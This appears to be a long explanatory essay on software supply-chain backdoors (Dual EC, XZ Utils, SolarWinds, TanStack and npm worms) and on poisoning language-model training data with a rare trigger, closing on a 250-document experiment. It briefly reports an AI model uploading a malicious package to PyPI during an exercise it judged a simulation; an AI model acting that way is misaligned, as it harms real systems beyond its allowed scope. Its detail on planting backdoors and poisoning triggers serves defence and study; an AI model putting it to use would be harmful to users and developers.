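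In October 2026 an internal model at the AI company Anthropic took less than half an hour to find where the seeds came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), they came from "just timestamps". Somebody had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998 and tried its outputs in order. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. He estimates that the NSA could have chosen from about a billion (2³⁰) combinations, given any second in two years and perhaps 16 candidates for each. The one specific method of sabotage that critics had proposed needed 2⁷⁰. His estimate allows for the fact that about half of the valid seeds in the sequence went unpublished, for reasons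 nobody has worked out. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the origin of the curves' base points remains unexplained, and the base point of P-256 is the *P* in Dual EC.

It would have been better to settle at the start how the standard's constants were chosen. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* derives a curve from the results of national lotteries in February 2016, which nobody could have known in advance or chosen.

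Open review is the other obvious defence. Reviewers found the weakness in Dual EC more than once, but dozens of certified products still included the generator in 2013. One reason was that the review was less open than it looked. ANSI's drafts cost money, and Kelsey has said that their public review was "not very public". In his own notes on a draft, he asked for "one of the NSA guys" to check the mathematics, which he felt unable to judge. The reviewers who found the weakness also had no power to remove it.

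A stricter rule would have excluded any component whose designers could not justify it. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, its output was biased, and the 2005 draft contained three other generators. NIST could have rejected it on those grounds without deciding what the NSA intended. Juniper was also slow to drop Dual EC. Its first repair, in December 2015, restored the old *Q*, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

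## A trusted volunteer: the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

At Juniper an intruder altered the source code in secret, but the maintainer of XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, gave the attacker the right to alter its code after the attacker had done more than a year of useful unpaid work on it. In February 2024 the attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, released a version with a backdoor into the remote login service of some Linux systems. A programmer who was looking into something else found the backdoor within five weeks.

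### From compression to remote login

Lasse Collin and a few others designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), it compresses files to about 70% of their size in the older gzip format, and it became a common way to package software for Linux. Collin continued to maintain XZ Utils in his spare time. Much of its code is in a library called liblzma, which other programs load to compress or decompress data. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils.

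Administrators usually control remote Linux computers through OpenSSH. Its server program, sshd, waits for connections and checks each user's key or password. OpenSSH does not use liblzma. But on many Linux systems, a program called systemd starts the other services and waits for each one to report that it is ready. To make sshd send this report, the developers of Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux changed it to load systemd's library, libsystemd, which loaded liblzma for unrelated purposes.

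A library runs inside the program that loads it, with the same rights. A change that let the login service send a short status message therefore gave the compression library full access to that service. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this change to sshd, so the backdoor could not work on them.

### Two years of useful work

Jia Tan's first patch, or proposed change, was sent to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021 and added a small file of settings for text editors. More patches followed, most of which still look harmless, and Collin accepted the first in early 2022.

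That April somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delay and said that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

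The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of these email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control. That seems likely, though nobody has proved it.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 he built his first release. (The name suggests a man, but nobody knows who used it.) Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 of the project's commits, or recorded changes, and 307 messages from its mailing list. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations. He also announced releases, answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code reasonably well. Przymus and Durieux argue that such work earns credit without attracting much scrutiny. Only eight of his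 commits were malicious, all from 2024.

Two earlier changes now look like preparation for the backdoor. In June 2023 a contributor called Hans Jansen proposed a feature that lets liblzma choose the fastest version of a function as it loads. Collin accepted it, and the backdoor later depended on it. In July Jia Tan switched the feature off in Google's automatic tests of the project, and gave a technical reason. Either change could have been innocent, but Jansen has no other known presence online, and in March 2024 he returned to urge Debian to adopt the version with the backdoor.

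### The two halves of the payload

Developers need damaged files to test whether a compression library handles them properly. The XZ Utils repository, the public store of the project's source code, already had a folder of these. According to an accompanying note, many had been made by hand, and there was no better source code for them than the files themselves. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added more. Two of them contained the compiled backdoor in scrambled form, and did nothing by themselves.

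The script that unscrambled them was in the release archive, which the maintainer prepared and from which Debian and Fedora built XZ Utils. Such archives normally contain generated files that are not in the repository. In the archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February, Jia Tan included an altered copy of a standard build script. It first checked whether it was running on an ordinary PC processor as part of a Debian or Red Hat type of package build. If so, it extracted the payload and built it into liblzma. Otherwise it did nothing, so a developer who compiled the program at home would get a clean copy. Someone reading the repository would find two odd test files that no code used, while the script was in the archive among tens of thousands of lines of generated text.

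When sshd started and loaded liblzma, the payload replaced the function that checks a common kind of digital signature. The attacker could then hide a command in a login attempt, and the server would run it before deciding whether to allow the login. Przymus and Durieux add that the attacker could have logged in with any password. Only the backdoor's maker had the private key needed to trigger it, so, like Dual EC, it was close to the NSA's idea of "nobody but us". Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that nobody has seen the code that the attacker meant to run through it.

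### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running tests on a pre-release version of Debian when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen strange errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the payload caused the delay by searching the program's memory for the functions it needed. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, and then found the script in the project's own archive. He told Debian privately on 28 March and the public the next day.

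By then the backdoor was in Debian's testing and unstable versions, the beta of Fedora 40, Fedora's development version and openSUSE. NixOS had distributed it too, although it was inactive there. The backdoor had not reached a stable release of Debian. Debian withdrew it within a day and then rebuilt the machines that compile its packages. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, reinstalled all its own machines that had run the affected versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

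In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* that more than 35 ready-made system images on the public site Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. Twelve were Debian's own, and people had built others on top of those. Binarly had searched only a small part of the site. Debian's maintainers left the old images up. The danger is limited, because the attacker would need to reach a container running sshd, but the case shows that a file can stay available long after it is withdrawn.

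### Openness or luck

Red Hat wrote that the episode "actually displayed" the strength of the open source community. The claim has some merit, because Freund could compare the archive with the repository himself, and other people took the payload apart as soon as he published his findings. A customer of a closed-source vendor could have done little more than report a slow login. Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, concludes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto) that only open source software can be trusted at all.

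But the source had been public for over a month when Freund noticed the delay, and packagers at several Linux projects had imported it without noticing the backdoor. Red Hat's testers had even begun to get the Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan published a plausible but irrelevant repair, and a day later replaced the two test files with versions that did remove the errors, saying that he was making the files easier to reproduce. Kekäläinen believes that without the half-second delay the backdoor would have survived for months or years. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, say that only luck and manual review stopped this and earlier known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open source projects.

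People acted quickly once Freund had a clue because the project was open, but the clue came from the attacker's carelessness. An attacker who had timed a login before the release might have left nothing to notice. Thompson's altered compiler was also discovered through a side effect that its author could have removed. The case is therefore good evidence that open projects can respond quickly to a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that they can find one. It also does not show how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered.

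### Who Jia Tan was

FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Jia Tan's identity was still unknown. In April 2024 The Intercept (2024) found no indication of whether a state, a criminal group or one person was responsible. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, the programmer Alejandro Colomar (2024) tried to work out Jia Tan's background and employer from the project's history, including the times of the commits. Two days later he admitted a mistake, which he had found with the help of a script by Jacob Bachmeyer (2024). Commit times are weak evidence anyway, because they come from the contributor's own computer, and its owner can set the clock.

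The patience, range of skills and supporting personas would fit a well-funded organisation, but one determined person could have managed all of it. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. One, in 2021, replaced a function in the archiving library libarchive with a less secure one, and nobody objected at the time.

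Others have tried the same approach. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported that several people with little previous involvement in one of its projects had written to ask for control of it, and that it had refused.

### Which defences would have worked

Code review would have had to catch the test files or the script. Jia Tan added the test files to the repository without asking anyone to review them, and a reviewer could not have read them anyway. Only another XZ developer might have wondered why there were new test files but no new tests. Kekäläinen concluded that a diligent Debian packager could not have spotted the script. One clue was its version number, which was 30, while genuine copies of the file had numbers such as 3 or 5.

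Automatic checks may do better. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that lets a project declare which files each build stage may read. Given a rule that the compiling stage must not read the test folder, Foreman issued two warnings, which named exactly the two poisoned files. An attacker who knew the rule could still hide the payload in a less convenient place. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the compiled library with an earlier version and correctly judged the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini misjudged them when it worked from its own summaries. The attack was already famous by then, so GPT-5 may have recognised it.

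Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that feeds random inputs to a new version of a program for ten minutes and looks for unusual requests to the operating system that the old version did not make. It caught 90% of backdoors planted in single commits and 83% of those in whole releases. They expect it would have stopped the earlier attacks on PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD. They don't say the same of XZ Utils, whose backdoor activated only inside sshd and so would probably have gone undetected in a test of the compression library. Lily also raised false alarms on 4.3% of harmless releases. At that rate, a distribution that imported 10,000 releases a year would have to investigate about 430 false alarms.

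Two-person approval might have helped, depending on who the second person was. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) considers a rule under which two of three parties must sign each release: the project's maintainer, a maintainer from a Linux distribution and an outside auditor. Jia Tan would then have needed to steal a second key or get the release past somebody else's inspection. But the obvious second person at XZ Utils was Collin, who trusted him. Collin had accepted Jansen's feature, and the records list him as the committer of one of the malicious changes, in which a tiny typo disabled a Linux security feature called Landlock. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked it. An outside auditor would be a better check, but somebody would have to find one for each of thousands of small projects.

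Building from the repository instead of the release tarball would have left out the script, and Arch Linux began building XZ Utils this way as soon as the news broke. In a Debian discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that Jia Tan would then have put the script in the repository. Another participant replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so more people might have noticed it there. This seems right, but a better chance of someone noticing is a modest gain.

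In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposes building the program twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Ordinary rebuilding would not have exposed the backdoor, since every rebuilder would have started from the same archive. When Malka tried his method on the malicious release, the two libraries matched, because the payload does not activate on NixOS. When he imitated a Red Hat build, the library built from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one built from the repository was 210. The comparison therefore has to run on the systems the attacker is targeting. It also fails if XZ Utils, which unpacks many source archives, has already corrupted the comparison tools.

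Reducing dependencies would have blocked the backdoor without anyone having to detect it. On 29 February 2024, five days after the first malicious release, a developer who was trimming systemd proposed that libsystemd should stop loading liblzma automatically. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions had adopted it, sshd would no longer have loaded the backdoor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that Jia Tan knew the change was coming and hurried. After the attack, OpenSSH's developers looked for a way to make the distributions' modification of sshd unnecessary. Of all the defences, reducing dependencies would have stopped the attack most surely, but it would have closed only the route through sshd, and Jia Tan had others in view. The sabotage of Landlock was unrelated to sshd, and on 20 March Collin, apparently in good faith, proposed listing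 Jia Tan as a maintainer of compression code in the Linux kernel.

### Support for maintainers

None of these measures would have dealt with how Jia Tan gained his authority, which was by helping an exhausted maintainer. One remedy is to pay the maintainers of important components. Kumar's and Ens's complaints had force because Collin really was short of time, and a paid maintainer could review more and refuse help more easily. But paying maintainers does not establish who a volunteer is, and a patient attacker can earn a paid maintainer's trust too.

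Another defence is to check who contributors are. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants in a meeting of US government software security specialists thought it important to know who had developed the software they used. But Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan behaved much like a keen and able newcomer, and that projects that treat such people with suspicion will lose some of them. They also expect language models to make it easier to build up a record of plausible contributions, and suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person using it.

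XZ Utils gained people before it gained much money. After the discovery, 322 people took part in discussions of its code, compared with 19 active developers in the months before, and a long-standing contributor from Gentoo became its second maintainer. Collin reviewed almost three years of commits and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. He writes on his page *xz backdoor* (2024) that he opened an account on the donation site Liberapay in January 2025, though Finnish fundraising law prevents him from accepting donations from people in Finland. The project is still active and released version 5.8.5 on 3 December 2026. The second maintainer may matter more than the donations, because Collin now has someone to share the work with and did not have to choose that person while strangers were telling him to step down.

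## Signed updates that carried malicious code: SolarWinds and TanStack

Jia Tan spent two years earning the right to release XZ Utils. The intruders at SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, instead broke into the computers that compiled its product. SolarWinds then signed the backdoored program and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

### The swap at SolarWinds

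The product was Orion, which administrators use to monitor servers and network equipment. According to SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, the intruders had access to the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested inserting code into Orion. The releases with the backdoor came out between March and June 2020. The company could not establish how the intruders first got in.

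CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the intruders inserted the backdoor. A hidden program on the build server checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, waited for the compilation to finish and put the original back. The stored source code never changed, so nobody could have found the backdoor by reviewing it. To avoid errors that the developers would have investigated, the program replaced the file only if it matched the exact version the intruders had prepared for, and the inserted code switched off compiler warnings about itself.

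SolarWinds signed the altered component on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the report that made the backdoor public. After installation, the backdoor waited 12 to 14 days before communicating. It then disguised its messages as data that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds, and stayed inactive if it found certain security tools running. A customer who tested the update for a week would have seen Orion working normally.

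Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, and many news reports gave this as the number hacked. But some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not receive instructions. SolarWinds estimated, from a sample of the address lookups that backdoored servers made, that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low figure, but says that US government estimates were consistent with it. SecurityWeek reports that the United States and others have attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. A spy service has good reason to use a backdoor sparingly, since each use might expose it. Many other customers had the backdoor in their networks for months without visible harm.

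FireEye, a security company, was among the customers the intruders hacked. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said in an interview quoted by Security Affairs that staff had noticed a login by an employee with two phones registered to receive login codes. They called the employee, who had not registered the second phone. FireEye then investigated how the intruders had got in. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) reports that the company's investigators went through 50,000 lines of source code before finding the backdoor in Orion. They found it in December 2020, nearly nine months after SolarWinds signed the component. As with XZ Utils, the discovery came from following up a small oddity elsewhere.

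### What an attestation adds to a signature

SolarWinds' signature was genuine, so customers who checked it learned only that the file came from SolarWinds. A provenance attestation is meant to give them more information by recording the build system and the source code. SLSA grades the builds that these records describe. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, which makes the record hard for an outsider to forge. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key.

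Level 2 can stop some common attacks. Someone who steals a maintainer's password and uploads a file from a laptop cannot supply an attestation that names the project's own build system, so users who insist on one will refuse the file. But Level 2 would not have stopped the SolarWinds intruders, because they were working inside the right build system during a build of the right source code, and an attestation would have named both correctly. Level 3 would have hindered them more, because their program stayed on the server from one build to the next, and a Level 3 build must start in an environment that earlier builds could not influence. Level 3 still depends on whoever runs the build service, since an intruder who controls the service can remove this isolation.

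SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and comparing the results. To go unnoticed, an intruder would now have to make the same change in all three. Meanwhile, the US government drew up new rules for its software suppliers.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of free components for building websites. One of its packages has about 12.7 million downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). The project released its packages through npm's trusted publishing, which needs no stored passwords. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks, gives the release task a short-lived token that proves its identity, and npm accepts new versions from whoever presents the token. Each version also gets a provenance attestation.

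The project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), and SLSA's analysis give the same account of the attack. On 10 May somebody copied the project's repository and used the copy to propose a change. To measure how the change would affect the size of TanStack's packages, an automated task ran the proposed code with the project's own rights, a mistake that GitHub had warned developers about.

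The stranger's code still could not publish anything, but it could write to the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that saves each task from fetching them again. The release task used the same cache. When the maintainers accepted some unrelated changes on 11 May, the release task started, loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's code. The code copied the short-lived token from the computer's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC it released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

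The malware accidentally broke the release task's tests. A failed test normally stops a release, but the attacker's code had bypassed that step. Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about 20 minutes. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), TanStack learned of the attack from these researchers rather than from its own alarms, and acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the tests had passed.

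Each malicious version ran as soon as somebody installed it. It searched the computer for credentials, including those for cloud services, GitHub and other computers, and sent them out through an encrypted messaging network. It then found other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware inside, which made it a worm, a program that spreads by itself. By SLSA's count, it reached more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral.

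Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran the malicious code at 19:21, about a minute after the first releases, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced the credentials it believed stolen but missed one. On 14 May an intruder used that credential to start copying all the company's repositories. Grafana Labs then received a ransom demand and refused to pay. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, and outside investigators found no sign that anybody had altered the code its users receive.

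### Valid attestations, but not Level 3

The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations. Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, the security company that detected the attack, described them the same day as valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, as did other reports. If that were right, an attacker would have defeated the highest level of SLSA's build standard.

According to SLSA's own analysis, the attestations were valid but not Level 3. The attacker had signed with the real token, so the records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release task and GitHub's build service. But npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent a build from putting false entries in another build's cache, reaching the platform's secrets or influencing the environment of a later build. The attack did all three, so a real Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. SLSA's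 supporters have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it seems sound, because the attacker could get from the size-measuring task to the release task only through the shared cache.

SLSA Level 3 would not have made TanStack safe in general, because SLSA does not cover the mistake that let the attacker in, and an attacker could have used the same mistake to steal other credentials. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by using a shared release procedure instead of writing its own, and its users then have to trust whoever controls that procedure.

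Stricter checks by users would not have helped either, because a firm that accepted packages only from TanStack's own repository and release task would have accepted all 84. The anomaly was that two release runs published packages even though they were marked as failed. Standard checking tools do not check for this, but according to SLSA's analysis, an alert for it would have exposed the attack within minutes.

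Isolation also makes no difference when the malicious code is in the source itself, as in the payroll example. On 4 August 2026 somebody took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used component for storing data, added malicious code to the real repository and let the real release process publish it. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* notes that the attestations worked perfectly and the attack still succeeded. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the next day that the worm, called ChainDrop, had spread to more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs between them. SC Media puts the number at more than 1,280.

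To address this problem, SLSA has added a Source Track, which records how each change entered the repository and whether it met the project's rules for review. Users who required this record could refuse a release whose source nobody had reviewed. This check still depends on the reviewer, however, and at XZ Utils the person most likely to review changes trusted the attacker.

### The package worms and the tools of AI developers

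TanStack's attackers, a group called TeamPCP, used a variant of a worm named Shai-Hulud. The first version spread through npm in September 2025, and GitHub responded by announcing tighter publishing rules in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. More attacks followed in 2026, some by worms and some by people who had taken over a maintainer's account. One hit Axios, a component that programs use to fetch data from the web, and Tech Jacks Solutions lists the hours when the malicious version was available. Another hit LiteLLM, a Python component that gives programs a common way to use different companies' AI models.

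Several later targets were also tools for AI developers. In September someone with access to a maintainer's account added malware to dforge-mcp, a program that connects AI models to other software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. That release also had a valid attestation. In October the target was a development kit from Tensorlake, whose service runs AI agents in isolated environments, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). In November somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the framework worked as usual while the malware ran in the background. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent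 Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that developers downloaded the two versions about 150 times.

| Malicious release | Date | Time until detection or removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | 24 March 2020 (signed) | Nearly nine months | FireEye |
| Axios | 31 March 2026 | 3 hours 8 minutes | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | About 20 minutes | InfoQ |
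| dforge-mcp | 9 September 2026 | 35 minutes 38 seconds | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Tensorlake | 8 October 2026 | About 11 minutes | Mishcon de Reya |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 17 November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes for a second version | TechRadar |

The times for 2026 are short partly because security companies now scan new packages automatically, and a program that starts searching for passwords as soon as it is installed is fairly easy to recognise. The table also leaves out undetected attacks. SolarWinds is probably a better guide to how long a patient attacker can go undetected.

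AI developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold credentials for cloud computing, paid AI services and publishing their own packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that ChainDrop searched for over 300 patterns, including the credentials of tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. Tensorlake isolates agents and the code they write, but this does not protect developers here because they install its kit directly on their own machines, where the malware ran.

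AI coding tools also give malware new ways to start. ChainDrop left a settings file in infected repositories that launched the malware whenever a developer began a session there with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A second file launched it when a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code. Developers could therefore be infected without installing any package. The worm also made its changes to repositories under the author name "claude", which may not stand out in a project where an AI model writes some of the code.

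In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI during a hacking exercise, and that 15 systems had installed the package. A misconfiguration had connected the exercise to the real internet. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased towards that view and that it had acted recklessly, though it had not tried to conceal its actions.

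### Which link each defence breaks

GitHub, which owns both GitHub Actions and npm, changed several defaults after these attacks. In June 2026, according to GitHub's summary, the standard step for fetching a project's code stopped fetching strangers' code in the situation that TanStack's size-measuring task had created. GitHub also stopped less trusted tasks from writing to the shared cache. These changes close the route used at TanStack, at least for projects that keep the defaults, but they don't protect a project whose maintainer's account has been stolen. To limit that risk, npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. A thief who takes over a maintainer's logged-in session can avoid this restriction because they don't need to do either.

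**Staged publishing** stops a project's automation from publishing directly to the public registry. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If TanStack had used this in May, the attacker could only have used the stolen token to put 84 unexpected versions in the queue. But the feature is optional, and until about January 2027, projects that do not use it can also keep publishing with tokens that skip the second proof, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Staged publishing would also do less against malware that altered a release the maintainers were expecting, as at SolarWinds, because they would probably approve it. It offers no protection when the maintainer is the attacker.

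Since July 2026 npm has also scanned new packages before anyone can install them, which usually takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). This blocks malware that the scanner recognises, but the malicious releases of dforge-mcp and Tensorlake still became available after GitHub announced the scans.

Turning off install scripts stops a package from running code when it is installed. The Shai-Hulud worms depended on these scripts to spread quickly. npm ran them by default for sixteen years, until version 12 in July 2026, while pnpm, another program for installing the same packages, stopped in January 2025, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. Some packages need their scripts, so developers can approve them one by one. The Tensorlake malware relied on an install script in October, which suggests that its makers expected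 many people to still be using older versions.

Malicious code can also run after installation. The code in dforge-mcp ran when someone started the program. Microsoft's Agent Framework came from PyPI, which npm's change does not affect. Its malware sat in a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even if developers never used the framework. Turning off install scripts gives defenders more time to find a malicious package, but developers who use the package will still run the code.

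**Waiting periods** use that time. The installing program refuses any version younger than a set age, such as one day, in the hope that someone will have found any malware by then. pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm has offered a delay since February, but it is off by default. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* notes that Yarn and Bun, two similar programs, have one too. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days except for security fixes. A one-day wait would have protected users from every 2026 attack in the table.

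Security companies examine packages without waiting, and they found the malware in the TanStack, ChainDrop and Agent Framework cases, so malware can still be discovered if everybody else waits. The bigger concern is that an attacker can wait too. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for at least 12 days, so a three-day delay would have achieved nothing, and Freund took five weeks to find the backdoor in XZ Utils. The setting can also fail without anyone noticing. *This week in package management* (2026) reports that one developer whose computer was infected in May had set a waiting period, but was using a version of pnpm too old to support it.

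A waiting period also cannot help with code that a website fetches again for each visitor. On 16 November 2026, in an attack that involved no package registry, hackers exploited a flaw at Optimizely, whose scripts help websites test different versions of their pages. The sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN, then served malware to visitors, as Krebs on Security's *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (2026) reports.

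Independent rebuilders build a project from its source code on their own systems. If they offer their copies for download, a fault in the original build system does not reach the people who install those copies. This would have worked against the TanStack attack, because the project's own source code was clean. SolarWinds's source code was also clean, but it was private, so outsiders could not have rebuilt it. The rebuilt copies do not need to match the originals, so the method works even for packages whose builds are not reproducible. Rebuilders would still pass on malicious source code, as in ChainDrop and dforge-mcp. An intruder at a popular rebuilder could also reach the users of many projects at once.

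All these measures try to keep malicious code from reaching a computer or starting there. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends also limiting what the code can do once it runs. He advises companies to delete each build environment after use, make credentials expire within the hour and block connections to any address that is not on an approved list. SolarWinds provides some evidence for blocking connections, since customers whose Orion servers had no internet access were not affected. Attackers have already got round approved lists in some cases. ChainDrop sent the credentials it stole to a public repository on GitHub, which most software developers would find hard to leave off their list.

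## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

The package worms of 2026 stole credentials from AI developers' computers. An attacker who wants to change an AI model itself may not have to break into anything, because developers collect much of their training data from web pages that anyone can write. The attacker can publish text designed to teach a model something and wait for a developer to collect it.

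### How a model learns a trigger

During pretraining, each weight adjustment makes the token that came next in a passage slightly more likely. The training program does this for every passage, regardless of who wrote it or why. If several passages contain the same strange word followed by abuse, the adjustments make the model more likely to produce abuse after that word.

ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* gives the example of a model that answers a question about a public figure normally, but insults her if the question ends with the made-up word "alimir123". The attacker teaches the model this trigger with a few examples that otherwise look normal.

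A much simpler program shows why a rare trigger works so well. Suppose the program predicts what follows a phrase by counting what followed it in the training data. If *k* poisoned documents and *c* ordinary ones contain the phrase, the program expects the attacker's continuation with probability

*k* / (*k* + *c*).

The phrase "the patient" might occur in a million ordinary documents, so 250 poisoned ones would give the attacker's continuation a probability of 0.025%. A made-up word occurs in no ordinary documents, so *c* is 0 and the probability is 1. The formula does not include the size of the whole dataset, so adding another billion documents without the word would not change the probability.

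Real language models do not count in this way, and they often need more than a few examples. But the comparison explains why ordinary text does little to weaken a backdoor's link between the trigger and the behaviour, and why that link hardly affects the model's answers to ordinary questions. Neither the text nor the questions contain the trigger.

### A percentage or a number

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so this would mean that an attacker has to write more to affect them and that the largest models are the safest. A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of the data, but it trained models of every size on the same amount of text. The attacker therefore always had the same number of documents, and the results could not show whether the percentage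 or the number mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, set out to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained every combination three times with different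 random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document started with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Anthropic explains that such a backdoor could make a model useless on any web page that contained the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful can be measured only after fine-tuning.

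They measured success by perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was visibly worse.

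With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

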